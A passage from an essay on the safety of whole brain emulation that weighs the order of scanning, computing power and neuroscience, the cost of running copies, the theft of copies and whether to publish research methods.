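Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They say existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers now train AI partly by having people approve or reject its answers. Marblestone and Payne think this changes how a system behaves but may not change its internal drives, and they hope mapping the brain's reward circuits will lead to a better method.

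Byrnes's argument is plausible, but it depends on wiring maps revealing little about how brains learn. The recent study of learning in the elephantnose fish is some evidence against that, because it relied partly on such a map. The fish's circuit is much simpler than the human cortex, so the study doesn't refute Byrnes, but it suggests that maps could help AI developers more than he expects.

Byrnes also warns that if engineers modelled the cortex well but made mistakes in the deeper regions, the copy could be as clever as the original person without having what made that person safe.

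### Does the order of discoveries matter?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the risk probably depends on whether scanning, computing power or an understanding of the brain comes first. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

The memo's prices show how large this difference could be. At $40,000 an hour, nobody could run millions of copies. But if the price halves every two years and the neuroscience isn't ready until 2064, a copy would by then cost about eight cents an hour, and an enormous population could appear soon after the first success. The price may well stop falling before that, but even ten halvings would bring it to $39 an hour.

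In Sandberg's model, computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. If computing power comes last, people get plenty of warning, because researchers can emulate small animals while they wait for bigger computers. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could be sudden, perhaps after years of little apparent progress. Neuroscience now looks more likely to come last than it was in Sandberg's model, because computers are closer to ready than the update rules are.

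Eckersley and Sandberg suggest more tentatively that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them, because there would be more emulations at the start. If scanning came last, developers might make huge numbers of copies from only a few brains, and those copies would share the same blind spots.

Early scanning has a serious drawback, though. A team that doesn't know which molecules matter may fail to record them, and it can't rescan the brain after destroying it. The volunteers would also have to trust whoever kept their scans, possibly for decades.

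That trust would depend on computer security, which Eckersley and Sandberg consider just as important as the order of discoveries. Emulation looks fairly safe if owners can protect their computers, but is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if thieves can easily take over other people's computing power.

Early copies would be awkward to steal. Sending a two-petabyte copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 19 days, and the thief would then need thousands of chips to run it. Once sending and running copies became easy, someone could steal a copy of a kind person, then edit and reset it until it obeyed.

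Eckersley and Sandberg also ask whether researchers should publish their methods and software. They think openness makes emulation safer if computers can be made secure and more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively recommend openness. But open methods would also make it easier for AI developers to use partial emulations, so anyone persuaded by the critics of emulation research would want to keep at least the work on learning private.
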